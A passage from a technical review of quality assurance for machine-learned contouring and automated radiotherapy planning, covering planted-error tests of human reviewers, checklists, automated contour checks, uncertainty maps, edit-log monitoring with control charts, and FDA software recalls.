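Court and colleagues tried two aids. In the second ten plans, the name of each PTV included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The two physicists who ignored margins still missed the errors, even though the labels revealed them, and Court and colleagues conclude that the labels did not help. Specificity rose for two of the other three physicists, from 50% to 75% and from 13% to 50%, but the second ten plans were for different patients. The three still raised false alarms in 13 of their 24 reviews of correct plans.

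As a second aid, the team added an outline 5 mm outside the CTV to the first ten plans for another review. It did not improve specificity. This may be partly due to the choice of 5 mm, because a correct prostate PTV would lie 1 mm outside this outline on most sides and 1 mm inside it at the back. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in this round, but only after hearing that margins were an issue.

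Margins are hard to check by eye. Two of the three physicists who checked them used an on-screen ruler, which is awkward for a three-dimensional margin around a small structure. The third recreated the margins in the hospital's own planning system, but differences of up to about 1 mm are normal when different programs expand the same contour, and the planted error at the back of the prostate was only 1 mm.

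The smaller margins still had a noticeable effect on the dose. The table gives the median D98% for the plans with wrong margins.

| Target | Goal | In the PTV used for planning | In the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

Every plan looked acceptable when assessed on its own PTV. The loss of 2.6 to 3.1 Gy is in the PTV, so the tumour would lose dose only when it moved into the missing part of the margin.

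Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change their conclusion, because the result was negative. They seem right that a clinic can't rely on this check, since two physicists who never look at margins are enough to make it unreliable. But five reviewers from one hospital are too few to give exact rates. Two of the five ignored margins, and the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The study also had no manually made plans for comparison, so it doesn't show that automation made the reviewers worse.

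### What the false alarms would cost

One in five plans in the test had a wrong margin. Such errors should be much rarer in practice, and the rarer they are, the smaller the share of flags that are real. If *p* is the share of plans that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong plans a reviewer catches and *c* the specificity, then

share of flags that are real = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

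Suppose 1% of plans are wrong and the reviewer catches all of them. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 are wrong and 990 are correct.

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 plans | Real flags in practice | Real flags in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 861 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 4.5 |
| 31% | 683 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 3.8 |
| 63% | 366 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 2.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 2 | – |

Assuming a true error rate of 1%, about 1 flag in 70 is real at 31% specificity, and even the best of the three physicists would be right only about once in 38 flags. Specificity would have to reach 99% for half the flags to be real. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the share of flags that are real would be about ten times smaller in the first two cases.

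Perfect detection with 31% specificity is unlikely to last in a working clinic. Someone has to investigate each flag, and colleagues who find nothing wrong dozens of times in a row will probably stop taking the flags seriously. The reviewer may also start letting doubtful margins pass.

Court and colleagues discussed remedies with the participants and ranked them roughly by likely effect. Default margins set by each institution came first, followed by an alert when a user changes them. The team is adding both to the software. Checklists, automated verification, training and warnings in the user guide ranked lower. Nobody has tested this ranking, and default values carry their own risk. Kisling and colleagues gave a risk score of 252 to the error in which a physician wants an unusual prescription but leaves the default in place. The plan then looks normal to every later reviewer, and the extra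 checks did not lower the score.

### A clearer form and an unnoticed gap

Nealon and colleagues (2023) tested three approval steps in the same software. Participants joined by video call, watched a training video and reviewed cases while thinking aloud. They believed the session was about usability and did not know that some cases contained errors.

The four trainee oncologists caught 75% of the errors in the service requests, missing two in total. All four complained about the layout, which crammed the lymph node selections for head and neck patients into a list. The developers reorganised the selections by side of the neck, and five new trainees caught every error in the same ten requests. The change is sensible and adds no work for reviewers, but the evidence that it helps is weak. If both layouts were equally good, both misses would still fall in the first group about 18% of the time.

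Five radiation therapists checked planning CT scans, and four of them caught all three planted errors. The fifth described every error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans. A test should therefore record both what reviewers notice and what they do with a faulty case.

The contour step went worst. The first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours. The team had deleted ten slices of the CTV in one set and one whole side of it in another, and the physicist caught one of the two errors. The session also exposed a software bug in which the report showed no edits to a contour with missing slices.

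The team fixed the bug and started again with five cases. They removed the CTV with a missing side after feedback that judging target shape is the physician's job, so the missing slices were the only planted error left. All three remaining physicists overlooked them, yet their average confidence in using the software was 4 out of 5.

Three misses out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as high as 63%, so the result does not prove that physicists never see such gaps. The physicists' explanations are more informative than the count. They saw uploading a file, matching structure names and approving a long PDF as a clerical step, and several also felt uncomfortable questioning a physician's contours. The test was based on the developers' ranking of 290 failure modes. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group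 concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours, which is where staff were least watchful.

Nealon and colleagues decided not to count this step as a quality check and to rely on the radiation oncologist's review instead. Admitting that a check doesn't work is better than keeping it for show, but they had not tested whether oncologists would catch what the step missed. Kisling and colleagues gave careless physician review the worst possible detectability score.

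### Do checklists help?

An earlier study by the same group suggests that checklists help somewhat. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues asked eight MD Anderson physicists to review ten automated plans, five of them with errors. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Since everyone used the checklist second, practice may explain part of the gain.

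Most of the physicists found the list too long, so the team cut it to 18 items that focused on the software's own failures. The team then randomly assigned 14 physics residents to review with or without the shorter checklist. Those with it caught 21 of 30 errors (70%), and those without it caught 21 of 40 (53%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Some residents dropped out of the checklist group, and if they were less diligent than those who stayed, the comparison makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

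The checklist's effect varied by error. None of the residents without it noticed a CTV that did not match the prescription, and only 17% of those with it did. A checklist can't teach people where the lymph nodes should be, even if it reminds them to look at the contour. Among the physicists, detection of a wrongly scaled dose rose from 25% to 75% with the checklist.

Nealon and colleagues do not report how many sound plans the reviewers flagged. Given the margin results, this is a serious gap, because a checklist that makes reviewers more suspicious could increase both detection and false alarms. Also, half of the plans contained errors, a far higher share than reviewers should see in practice.

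### Tests of adaptive sessions

No one appears to have published detection rates for planted errors in an online adaptive session. The nearest attempt is *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (Forghani, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), in which staff from two American centres scored 41 Ethos incidents and rebuilt three of them in an emulator for team training.

In the first incident, someone accidentally drew part of a pancreatic target outside the zone set around it for planning, and nobody noticed until a scan in the middle of treatment. In the emulator version, part of the liver received the full 10 Gy meant for the tumour in that session. In the second incident, the stomach moved into the high-dose region while staff were preparing the plan. In the third, the patient's arm was in the wrong position.

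The exercises let staff practise on the actual screens, but Forghani and colleagues have not measured whether staff catch more errors afterwards. With little extra work, a clinic could turn the exercises into a hazard test by mixing the faulty sessions with sound ones, not telling staff which are which, and scoring their responses.

Detection rates from the Houston tests may not apply to adaptive sessions. Most reviewers in the checklist study took up to half an hour per plan, while adaptive staff have only a few minutes. But adaptive staff may also have an advantage, since they see the same patient every day and could recognise a target that has suddenly changed shape. Only a test under session conditions would show which effect is larger.

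### Running a test in a clinic

The safest place to test reviewers with planted errors is an emulator with anonymised past sessions, because an error planted in a real session could reach the patient. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi-vendor environment* describes a clinic whose staff rehearsed adaptive sessions on a phantom several times a day in the week before their first patient. Some of those rehearsals could have included planted errors.

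The clinic's own incidents and failure ranking are good sources of errors to plant. In Balaji and colleagues' list of 300 failures for adaptive treatment, 144 involve human or process factors and 124 involve contouring. A few errors that the clinic considers easy to spot are also worth including, given how many trainees missed the wrong lymph nodes. For plan review, *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions* (Gay, Gronberg and colleagues) describes ways to introduce dose errors of a chosen size and location that look realistic to experienced clinicians. *Simulation training in radiation oncology* (Schell, Beavis and colleagues, 2025) also points to an AAPM working group's set of test patients with known errors.

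The team should decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. The table lists some suggested cases for an adaptive clinic that uses a 5 mm margin.

| Planted fault | Who reviews it | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Target contour missing 10 mm on one side | Whoever approves targets | The corrected edge is close enough to the true one for the margin to cover it |
| Rectum contour that stops two slices short | Whoever reviews influencers | The reviewer restores it before the software moves the target |
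| Template with a 3 mm margin | Physicist, before the first session | The physicist stops the plan and names the margin |
| Old plan selected instead of the adapted plan | Whoever approves treatment | The reviewer refuses to treat |
| No fault | Everyone | The reviewer approves it without a harmful edit |

Guberina and colleagues found that physicians often correct only part of a contouring error they notice, so the team should measure the remaining error in millimetres. Cases without errors need as much attention as those with them, because they show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Schell and colleagues recommend setting the required sensitivity and specificity in advance.

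Reviewers should not know how many errors there are or what kind, but the clinic can tell staff that tests take place from time to time, which is fairer than a surprise. Sessions should include time pressure and the usual interruptions. It also makes sense to start with several cases without errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that readers would come to trust the system, and the wrong ones appeared only after that.

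If too many cases are faulty, reviewers become suspicious, but if too few are, the test takes too long. For a test of checking software, *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* describes planting errors in 5% of plans. At that rate, a clinic would need 400 reviews to include 20 errors. At 10%, ten people could review 20 sessions each, with two errors in each person's set. If they caught all 20, a miss rate of up to 14% would still be plausible, and that assumes the reviewers are alike. The Houston physicists were not. Two of them never checked margins, which an average would have hidden, so the clinic should look at each person's results as well as the average.

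When reviewers miss an error, the clinic should ask them why before sending anyone for more training. If several people miss the same error, the screen or the division of work is a more likely cause than a lack of training. Reviewers may also not finish extra training, as only 29% of the residents in the checklist study had gone through all their training material. After making a change, the clinic needs to repeat the test with new reviewers or new errors, because people remember the old ones. A major software update is also a good reason to repeat the test.

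Nealon and colleagues plan to let users work with the software once they catch every error in a set of test plans, with more training for those who fail. Repeated attempts can make this rule much weaker than it looks. If a test has five errors and someone catches each one 70% of the time, they have a 17% chance of catching all five in one attempt, but a 60% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, even if their skill doesn't improve. The first attempt is the fairest measure of how someone would do with a patient, so the clinic should keep that score even if they pass later.

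## Adding automated checks and monitoring use

Software can catch some errors that reviewers miss. In published tests, automated checks have caught roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of bad target contours, but most also flagged a large share of good ones. A check adds little if it fails on the same patients as the reviewer. Clinics also need to keep monitoring a tool once it is in use, because an update can make some contours worse, and staff may edit less carefully as they get used to the software.

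### Comparing contours with a second model

The most direct check has another model contour the same image and flags the case if the two contours differ too much. The limit is hard to set because experts also differ. The check for TOPGEAR, an international trial of chemotherapy and radiotherapy before stomach cancer surgery, bases its limit on that disagreement. Chlap, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an automated contour quality assurance tool*, had five radiation oncologists draw the CTV for ten patients, then trained models to predict the region that all five included and the region that at least one included. The check treats the band between the edges of these regions as acceptable and flags a contour that goes too far outside it.

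In this first version, a limit that caught 31 of 33 bad contours also flagged 15 of 32 good ones. A later version measured how far a contour fell short of the band. Wu reports in *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance* that this version caught 91% of violations in 50 test cases and flagged 39% of the good contours.

The largest test, in ESTRO's 2026 abstracts, covers 213 target contours. The check wrongly passed 7 and wrongly flagged 52, for a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 62%. Most of the flagged contours were too small. The percentages imply that about 76 of the 213 broke the protocol, far more than a clinic should see. If only 5% did, about one flag in nine would be correct. The 213 probably also include some of the cases used to develop the check, which may inflate its measured accuracy. Clinicians drew these contours, so the test doesn't measure how well the check finds a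 contouring model's errors.

A similar check has run live in NINJA, a prostate cancer trial. Holloway, Chlap and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an automated contour quality assurance tool*, report that it flagged 31 of 51 cases. Reviewers sent back two of those 31 and found nothing wrong with the 20 that passed. Two bad contours are too few to measure sensitivity, since a check that misses three-quarters of errors would still catch both about 6% of the time. The reviewing oncologists could also see the check's report, so a pass may have influenced their verdict. TROG Cancer Research (2025), the group behind the trial, says the check saved reviewers up to 60 minutes per case. However, TROG's central team had to do a lot of work to prepare the data, which there is no time for in an online session.

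Results also vary by structure. *Automatic radiotherapy delineation quality assurance on prostate* tested a second model on planning MRI scans and counted a contour as bad if it needed major correction.

| Structure | Bad contours caught | Good contours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 93% | 7% |
| Gel spacer | 90% | 5% |
| Rectum | 74% | 14% |
| Prostate CTV | 73% | 14% |

The check missed more than a quarter of the bad target contours.

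### When two checks miss the same errors

An automated check that misses a fifth of errors can still be useful if the reviewer catches most of the errors it misses. *Deep learning for contour quality assurance for RTOG 0933* describes such a check for contours of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory that the trial aimed to spare during whole-brain radiotherapy. The check missed 17% of bad contours on the left side and 21% on the right.

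Suppose the check and the reviewer each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 20%, and the check has added nothing. For anything in between, with *r* as the correlation between their misses,

share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16 × *r*

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

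Different contouring products can fail on the same patients. In Fan and colleagues' abdominal study, most of the worst stomach contours from both Radformation and Limbus were on barium scans. Products can also share a model, as AutoContour version 5 and Limbus Contour do for some organs on cone-beam images. A clinic that used one to check the other on those organs would probably be comparing a model with itself.

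The hippocampus check tended to miss bad contours that agreed closely with the model's own, although the difference was statistically significant only on the right side. Any check based on comparison has this weakness, because it treats agreement as a sign of quality. The problem is worse in online treatment, where reviewers start from the software's contour and often keep much of its error. If a second model trained on similar scans makes the same mistake, its contour will match the reviewed one and the check will miss the error.

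A clinic can run the automated check on the faulty cases from its hazard test and count the errors that both the check and the reviewers miss. That count matters more than the check's overall sensitivity.

### Size, shape and the patient's earlier contours

Some checks use only a contour's size and shape. They ignore the image, so a poor scan that causes errors in the contouring model can't affect them in the same way. *Predictive modeling using shape statistics*, for example, describes a classifier that works regardless of scanner type and was trained on 312 kidney contours to recognise poor ones.

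Amal Joseph Varghese and colleagues tested a simpler method on 33 chest structures in a study in ESTRO's 2026 collection. They used 1,000 planning scans to find the normal range of six features, including length, width and roundness, then flagged contours far outside that range in 441 other scans. For the median structure, the check flagged 1.8% of contours, and about 40% of the flagged contours had real errors. The rest were flagged because of unusual anatomy or organs cut off at the edge of the scan. False alarms therefore affected about 1% of contours, but the team has not yet studied how many errors the check misses.

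Comparing a contour's size with those from a large group of patients could miss a lot. For example, the cap missing from the spherical tumour described earlier shortens its contour only from 60 to 50 mm. Tumour size varies far more than that between patients, so the shortened contour would look normal. The same patient's approved planning contour is a much better comparison, because a 10 mm loss stands out if the target normally keeps its size.

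This is why it helps to compare each day's contours with the patient's earlier ones, as in the workflow that flags a volume change of more than 20%. The comparison needs to include the planning contour as well as the previous day's. The San Diego patient's prostate contour was missing its top at all ten fractions, so each day's contour would have matched the last. A comparison with the planning contour would probably have revealed the error at the first fraction, since about 31% of the target was missing.

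*An automated workflow for patient-specific quality control of contour propagation* seems to be the nearest published test of such a comparison. It covered the parotid glands of head and neck patients. The team created errors by mislabelling contours and by adding noise to scans before software transferred the contours between scans. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90 or 0.85, depending on which of two observers supplied the reference. An AUC of 0.90 means that the check ranks a bad contour as more suspicious than a good one 90% of the time. The check would probably do worse on real errors, because a mislabelled gland is easier to spot than a contour that stops 5 mm short.

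### Uncertainty maps

An uncertainty map colours the image to show where a model's output is least stable. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a prostate model on 434 patients, leaving out a different tenth of the patients each time. They ran all ten on each new scan and mapped how much the results differed at every point. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. *Clinical target volume delineation quality assurance for MRI-guided prostate radiotherapy* describes a check of target contours that uses this method.

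These maps are least reliable for anatomy that is missing from the training data, which is where a clinic needs them most. Any two of the ten versions share eight-ninths of their training data, so all ten can make the same error, and the map would then show low uncertainty over a wrong contour. Rogowski and colleagues left out patients with metal hip implants, for example, so agreement between the versions would be poor evidence of accuracy in such a patient. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) adds that many researchers test whether a model's confidence is right on average, but not whether the map marks real errors when a reviewer has time to inspect only a small part of the image.

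In the Swedish study by Rogowski and colleagues, four experienced oncologists edited the same 35 cases twice, first without the map and at least four weeks later with it. Three of them worked 14% to 33% faster with the map, and the fourth only estimated the time. Editing changed most in the regions of lowest uncertainty, where the oncologists edited half as many voxels of the prostate target with the map, although the team had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain regions. The ratings of the oncologist who found the map unhelpful changed most. Nobody measured whether the final contours were more accurate, so the oncologists may have skipped unnecessary edits or left errors in place. One of them warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

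Practice could explain the time saved in the Swedish study, where the map always came second. In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), Maruccio, Simões and colleagues varied the order by having six clinicians edit some cases with a map and some without in each of two sessions. To make sure the maps were meaningful, the team based them on disagreement between five experts, but told the clinicians that a model had produced them. According to the abstract in ESTRO's collection, the median editing time was 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 without. It fell from 6.2 minutes in the first session to 3.4 in the second, a larger drop than any in the Swedish study.

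The clinicians in the rectal study had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. Workload, mood and memory of earlier cases influenced their editing more than the maps did. However, the starting contours were good, and a map might help more when they are poor.

In *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an uncertainty map could help, using a simulation on prostate MRI scans from ten patients. Replacing only the most uncertain parts of the software's contours with the expert's version raised the Dice coefficient from 0.80 to 0.87 and roughly halved both the remaining editing work and the target dose error.

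That result holds only if reviewers correct the highlighted parts perfectly. If they left 70% of the error, as physicians did on average in the study by Guberina and colleagues, and the dose error fell in proportion, their corrections would remove about 15% of the dose error instead of 50%. The other half of the dose error lay outside the highlighted parts, where a reviewer guided by the map might not look.

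### Predicting which contours need review

Software can also use its uncertainty to predict whether a contour as a whole is poor. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports a classifier that does this for chest contours using three measures of uncertainty, where "poor" means a Dice coefficient below about 0.92. The classifier's AUC was 0.960 on 2,745 contours from 305 patients.

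That figure combines nine structures, and some are much harder to contour than others. A classifier can score well just by rating every oesophagus as riskier than every lung, which doesn't help a reviewer decide which oesophagus contours to check. The AUCs for individual structures were lower. The paper proposes accepting confident contours of easy structures automatically and sending the target and oesophagus to a reviewer. This seems reasonable for a lung far from the target, but less so for an organ whose contour guides the target contour.

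*Streamlining the Verification of Radiotherapy Contours by Identifying Clinically Relevant Subsections* (Choo, 2024) describes a method for finding where a contouring error would affect the dose. The software expands each organ at risk by 1, 3 and 5 mm, checks whether the plan would then break a dose limit, and marks any spot where it would for review. In 92 brain radiosurgery plans, it flagged 12 contours in 11 plans. Two physicists inspected the marked spots and found one contour that was off by an average of 1.75 mm, against a tolerance of 1 mm.

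The physicists did not inspect the other 81 plans, so the study could not measure the check's sensitivity. The check does not cover target contours, and it could also miss an organ contour that is wrong by more than 5 mm. But it makes good use of limited time, and a clinic could run it on the adapted plan while staff review the dose.

### Rerunning the same scans after every update

A new software version can change contours without warning, particularly if the manufacturer has a change control plan that lets it update a model without a new clearance. The clinic can detect these changes by keeping a fixed set of scans and running every version on them.

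Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, tested three versions of Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion Organs RT at a hospital in Tokyo, using scans of 109 patients and expert contours of 28 organs. To save work, they first compared each version with the one before. An organ counted as changed if the two versions had a Dice coefficient below 0.99, a mean distance above 0.5 mm or a Hausdorff distance above 2 mm. Nine organs had changed, and only those needed a comparison with the expert contours.

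The bladder improved, and so did the brain, mainly because the new version left out the brainstem. A hospital that counts the brainstem as part of the brain would have seen that contour get worse. The rectum did get worse in Tokyo:

| Rectum, compared with expert contours | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice coefficient | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mean Hausdorff distance | 7.6 mm | 11.3 mm |
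| Largest Hausdorff distance | 11.6 mm | 56.8 mm |

In the worst case, the new version drew a separate patch well away from the rectum. In other cases, the contour stopped too early at the lower end. The manufacturer's documentation did not mention the change, and a clinic that tracked only the average Dice coefficient would have missed it. The increase in the mean Hausdorff distance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team tested many organs, so it could be due to chance. Even so, the stray patch is a real failure that a clinic would want to know about before using the new version.

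The strict first comparison was useful because it detected a change in the bladder contours that the looser limits Tomita and colleagues describe as typical would have missed. The contours improved on average, but in one patient the new bladder contour included the prostate.

For adaptive treatment, the fixed set needs daily images as well as planning scans. It should also include the difficult patients from commissioning and any later case in which the tool failed. Staff can use an emulator to test a new version on this set before it reaches the treatment machine.

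A fixed set of test scans can't reveal changes in the clinic's own patients or scanners. Jin, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *A quality assurance framework for routine monitoring*, argue for routine monitoring because a model's training data usually differ from the scans it is used on in the clinic. Tomita and colleagues cite a study in which a model's performance fell substantially on scans from later years. To notice such a drop, a clinic has to monitor the contours of its current patients.

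### What edit logs can reveal

The easiest way to monitor contouring in current patients is to save each automatic contour and compare it with the approved one. A log of these comparisons should record the organ, the reviewer, the software version and the size of the edit. A rise in edits to one organ suggests a problem with the tool or the images, while differences in how reviewers edit contours for similar patients suggest that they apply different standards.

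In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues measured how much four radiographers edited AI contours for more than 400 patients at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They used surface Dice, a score that rises as people edit less. For 13 of 14 structures, staff edited less in routine work than they had at commissioning. For the brain, only one of the four radiographers still corrected the contours about as much as before. After the team showed staff the results, another radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days.

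Doolan and colleagues interpret high similarity as a sign of automation bias and the drop in the score as an improvement. Both readings are plausible, but the log isn't enough to confirm either. Reviewers may edit little because the contours are good, because they have learned which errors don't matter, or because they have stopped checking. The radiographer whose score dropped may have started catching real errors or may have edited more because colleagues were watching. The team did not report whether the contours became more accurate. Two authors also work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

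In *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) studied contours that five radiation therapists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had edited for 195 head and neck patients. For each therapist and organ, the team picked the cases with the least, median and most editing. All five therapists then rated these contours without knowing who had edited them.

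The therapist who edited the left parotid gland least received the lowest ratings, with colleagues accepting an average of 2.2 out of 3 contours. Another therapist edited the oral cavity more than the others and also averaged only 2.2. So both heavy and minimal editing can be a warning sign. But the averages are based on just three contours per therapist and organ, and colleagues may accept inaccurate contours, especially if they share the same habits.

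The choice of reference also matters in long-term monitoring. The 33-month Danish programme in ESTRO's collection compares automatic contours with the versions that clinicians adjusted. For the parotid glands, 95% of the differences in mean dose were within about 1.1 Gy. This is reassuring, but any error the clinicians overlooked counts as agreement.

### A control chart for edits

Edit rates vary from week to week by chance, so a clinic needs a rule for deciding when to investigate a change. Manufacturers have long used control charts for this, plotting a measurement over time and investigating points that fall more than three standard deviations from its usual average.

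Statistical process control already has some use in radiotherapy. Mehrens, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool*, applied it to doses from the Radiation Planning Assistant. In a breast cancer trial, *Automated contouring and statistical process control for plan quality* reports that dose limits based on automatic contours flagged five plans (5%). One plan needed editing, two were acceptable variations, and two had poor automatic contours.

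Suppose staff normally edit the rectum in 30% of fractions, and the clinic reviews its log in batches of 50. The expected number of edited fractions is 50 × 0.3 = 15, and the standard deviation is

√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.24

The limits are therefore 15 ± 9.7, or 5.3 and 24.7. A batch with 4 edited fractions falls below the lower limit. If nothing had changed, a count that low would occur in only about one batch in 6,000, so somebody should look into it. The same applies to a batch with 25 or more edited fractions, which is above the upper limit.

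This calculation treats every fraction as independent, which is too optimistic. If the 50 fractions come from five patients with ten each, and one patient's rectum is easy to contour every day, the counts will vary more. With a correlation of 0.2 between fractions of the same patient, the standard deviation rises to 3.24 × √(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 5.4. The lower limit then falls below zero, so even a batch with no edits would not count as unusual. A clinic should set its limits from the spread of its own past batches, or include only a few fractions from each patient.

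Gradual changes are harder to spot. If the true edit rate fell from 30% to 20%, a batch of 50 independent fractions would be below the lower limit only about 5% of the time, so the clinic would wait an average of about 20 batches for a warning. A common extra rule is to investigate whenever eight batches in a row are below the average, which here is 15 edited fractions per batch. After this drop, the first eight batches would all be below 15 about 60% of the time. Separate charts for each reviewer also help, because one person who has stopped editing may barely change the department's total.

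### Redrawing a sample without the software

When a chart shows a drop in edits, the clinic first checks for ordinary explanations, such as a new software version, a different mix of patients or a change in reviewers. If none of these fits, someone should contour a sample of the same images without seeing the automatic or approved contours. Comparing both with the blind contours distinguishes between the remaining possible causes, provided the clinic has similar measurements from before the drop.

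| Automatic contours, compared with blind ones | Approved contours, compared with blind ones | Likely reason for fewer edits |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than before | As close as before, or closer | The tool has improved |
| No change | No change | Staff have stopped making unnecessary edits |
| No change | Further away | Staff are missing more errors |
| Further away | Further away | The tool has got worse, and staff haven't noticed |

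The person who redraws the contours needs the planning scan and its approved target, just as reviewers do during a session. A second person should redraw some of the same images to show how much two blind contours normally differ. The sample should include plenty of fractions that nobody edited, since a log of edits can't reveal errors in those fractions.

It makes sense to redraw a sample of approved contours regularly as well as after a warning, because a clinic where reviewers have always missed the same error will never see a drop in edits. The work is manageable if the clinic limits it to targets and the organs that guide them. If 2% of approved contours contain a serious error, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. A clinic could reach 100 in a year by redrawing two contours a week.

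## Learning from incidents and recalls

Few departments treat enough patients to see a rare failure more than once, but recalls and incident reports let them learn from failures elsewhere. So far, these records contain little about machine-learned contours or online adaptation. One recall concerns structures built from deep-learning contours, and a few reports describe wrong contours or altered targets that reached patients. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence of safety, because staff fix most contour errors as routine edits and may never notice the rest.

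### What each record covers

| Record | Who reports | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| FDA recalls | Manufacturers | Which versions have a known fault, and how to work around it |
| MAUDE, FDA's adverse-event database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, which must report; others may | Injuries and malfunctions linked to a particular product |
| RO-ILS, the US radiotherapy incident system | Clinics that choose to take part | How a mistake or near miss happened |
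| UK national system | All NHS radiotherapy providers and some private ones, voluntarily | Which steps of treatment produce the most reports |
| Danish national database | Healthcare staff, who must report serious events and near misses | Events across the whole health service, which radiotherapy centres then sort with their own codes |

The FDA counts corrections as recalls, so a software recall can consist of an emailed warning followed by a patch. A poor contour would probably not lead to a recall. Varian's release rule for Ethos models allows larger contour corrections in up to 20% of test cases, so a rectum contour that stops two slices short may be within the product's expected performance, in which case the company would have no defect to fix.

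### The RayStation recall

In RayStation, RaySearch's planning system, users can build new structures from a neural network's organ contours, for example by adding a margin, turning a solid rectum into a rectal wall, or subtracting the target from the bladder. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023), number Z-2039-2023, these operations gave wrong results in versions 8B to 10B when users applied them directly to the network's contours.

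The software then calculated dose statistics for the wrong structure. A clinician relying on them could approve a plan that should have failed, and a good plan could look unacceptable.

Suppose a clinic adds 5 mm around the spinal canal and allows at most 45 Gy in the enlarged structure. The dose is 38 Gy at the edge of the canal and rises by 2 Gy per millimetre towards the tumour. With the correct margin, the highest dose in the structure is 48 Gy and the plan fails. If the software adds only 3 mm, the highest dose appears to be 44 Gy and the plan passes. A reviewer who checks only the canal contour will miss the error because the contour itself is correct.

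On January 22, 2021, RaySearch emailed its customers and told them to convert the network's contours to another format, either ordinary contours or a surface mesh, before using the three functions. This suggests that the functions mishandled the format in which the software stored the network's output. The fault lay in this later processing, so it could occur even if the network's contours were accurate. RaySearch fixed it in the next service pack, 10B SP1. The recall covered five systems in the United States, and FDA's record mentions no injuries.

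Commissioning tests that compare contours with an expert's would have missed this fault. A clinic can look for such faults by adding a 5 mm margin to a contour the network has drawn and measuring the result. The test has to use a network contour because adding the margin to a hand-drawn one would have worked.

### Recalls without machine learning

Conventional software can have almost the same fault. Philips recalled its Pinnacle planning system in August 2025 because it could incorrectly expand or contract a structure for patients who were not lying on their backs, head first. The recall affected 810 units worldwide, according to PlainRecalls, a website that republishes recall notices. Nothing in either notice suggests that machine learning caused a wrong margin.

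The release that fixed RayStation's first fault was later recalled for another fault that, like the first, did not involve automatic contouring. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2026) concerns certain structures that start out empty, such as a bolus, a layer of material placed on the skin. If a user drew one in after calculating the dose, the software did not mark the dose as out of date. The clinician could then be looking at a dose calculated without the bolus.

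In 2021, FDA also recorded a recall of ViewRay's MRIdian, an MR-linac with its own planning software. The table shows how long each of the four recalls took to appear in FDA's public database.

| Recall | Company started it | FDA posted it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayStation, structures built from network contours | January 22, 2021 | June 29, 2023 | 888 days |
| FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ViewRay Treatment Planning and Delivery System* (2021) | May 4, 2021 | June 9, 2021 | 36 days |
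| FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Pinnacle Radiation Therapy Planning System* (2025) | August 5, 2025 | September 16, 2025 | 42 days |
| RayStation, outdated dose | November 28, 2025 | January 16, 2026 | 49 days |

The gap of more than two years for the first recall looks unusual. FDA closed that recall four days after posting it, so a hospital that relied on the database would have learned of the fault long after RaySearch's warning. Manufacturers' notices are faster, provided they reach the people who use the software and not just the person who bought it.

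A search by product code can also miss a relevant recall. FDA filed the recall about network contours under the planning code, MUJ, rather than the contouring code, QKB. Web searches found no recall or safety notice for Ethos, but they didn't cover MAUDE or include each contouring product by name, so they can't rule one out.

### Reports about machine-learning devices

MAUDE holds at least 266 reports about machine-learning devices from January 2015 to October 2021. Mammography accounts for 69% of them and radiotherapy planning for 5%, or 13 reports. In 82% of the reports, the main problem was the data going into the device, such as an incomplete scan. Only 7% involved problems with how people used the devices, but 56% of those reports described harm, compared with 13% of the reports about device faults.

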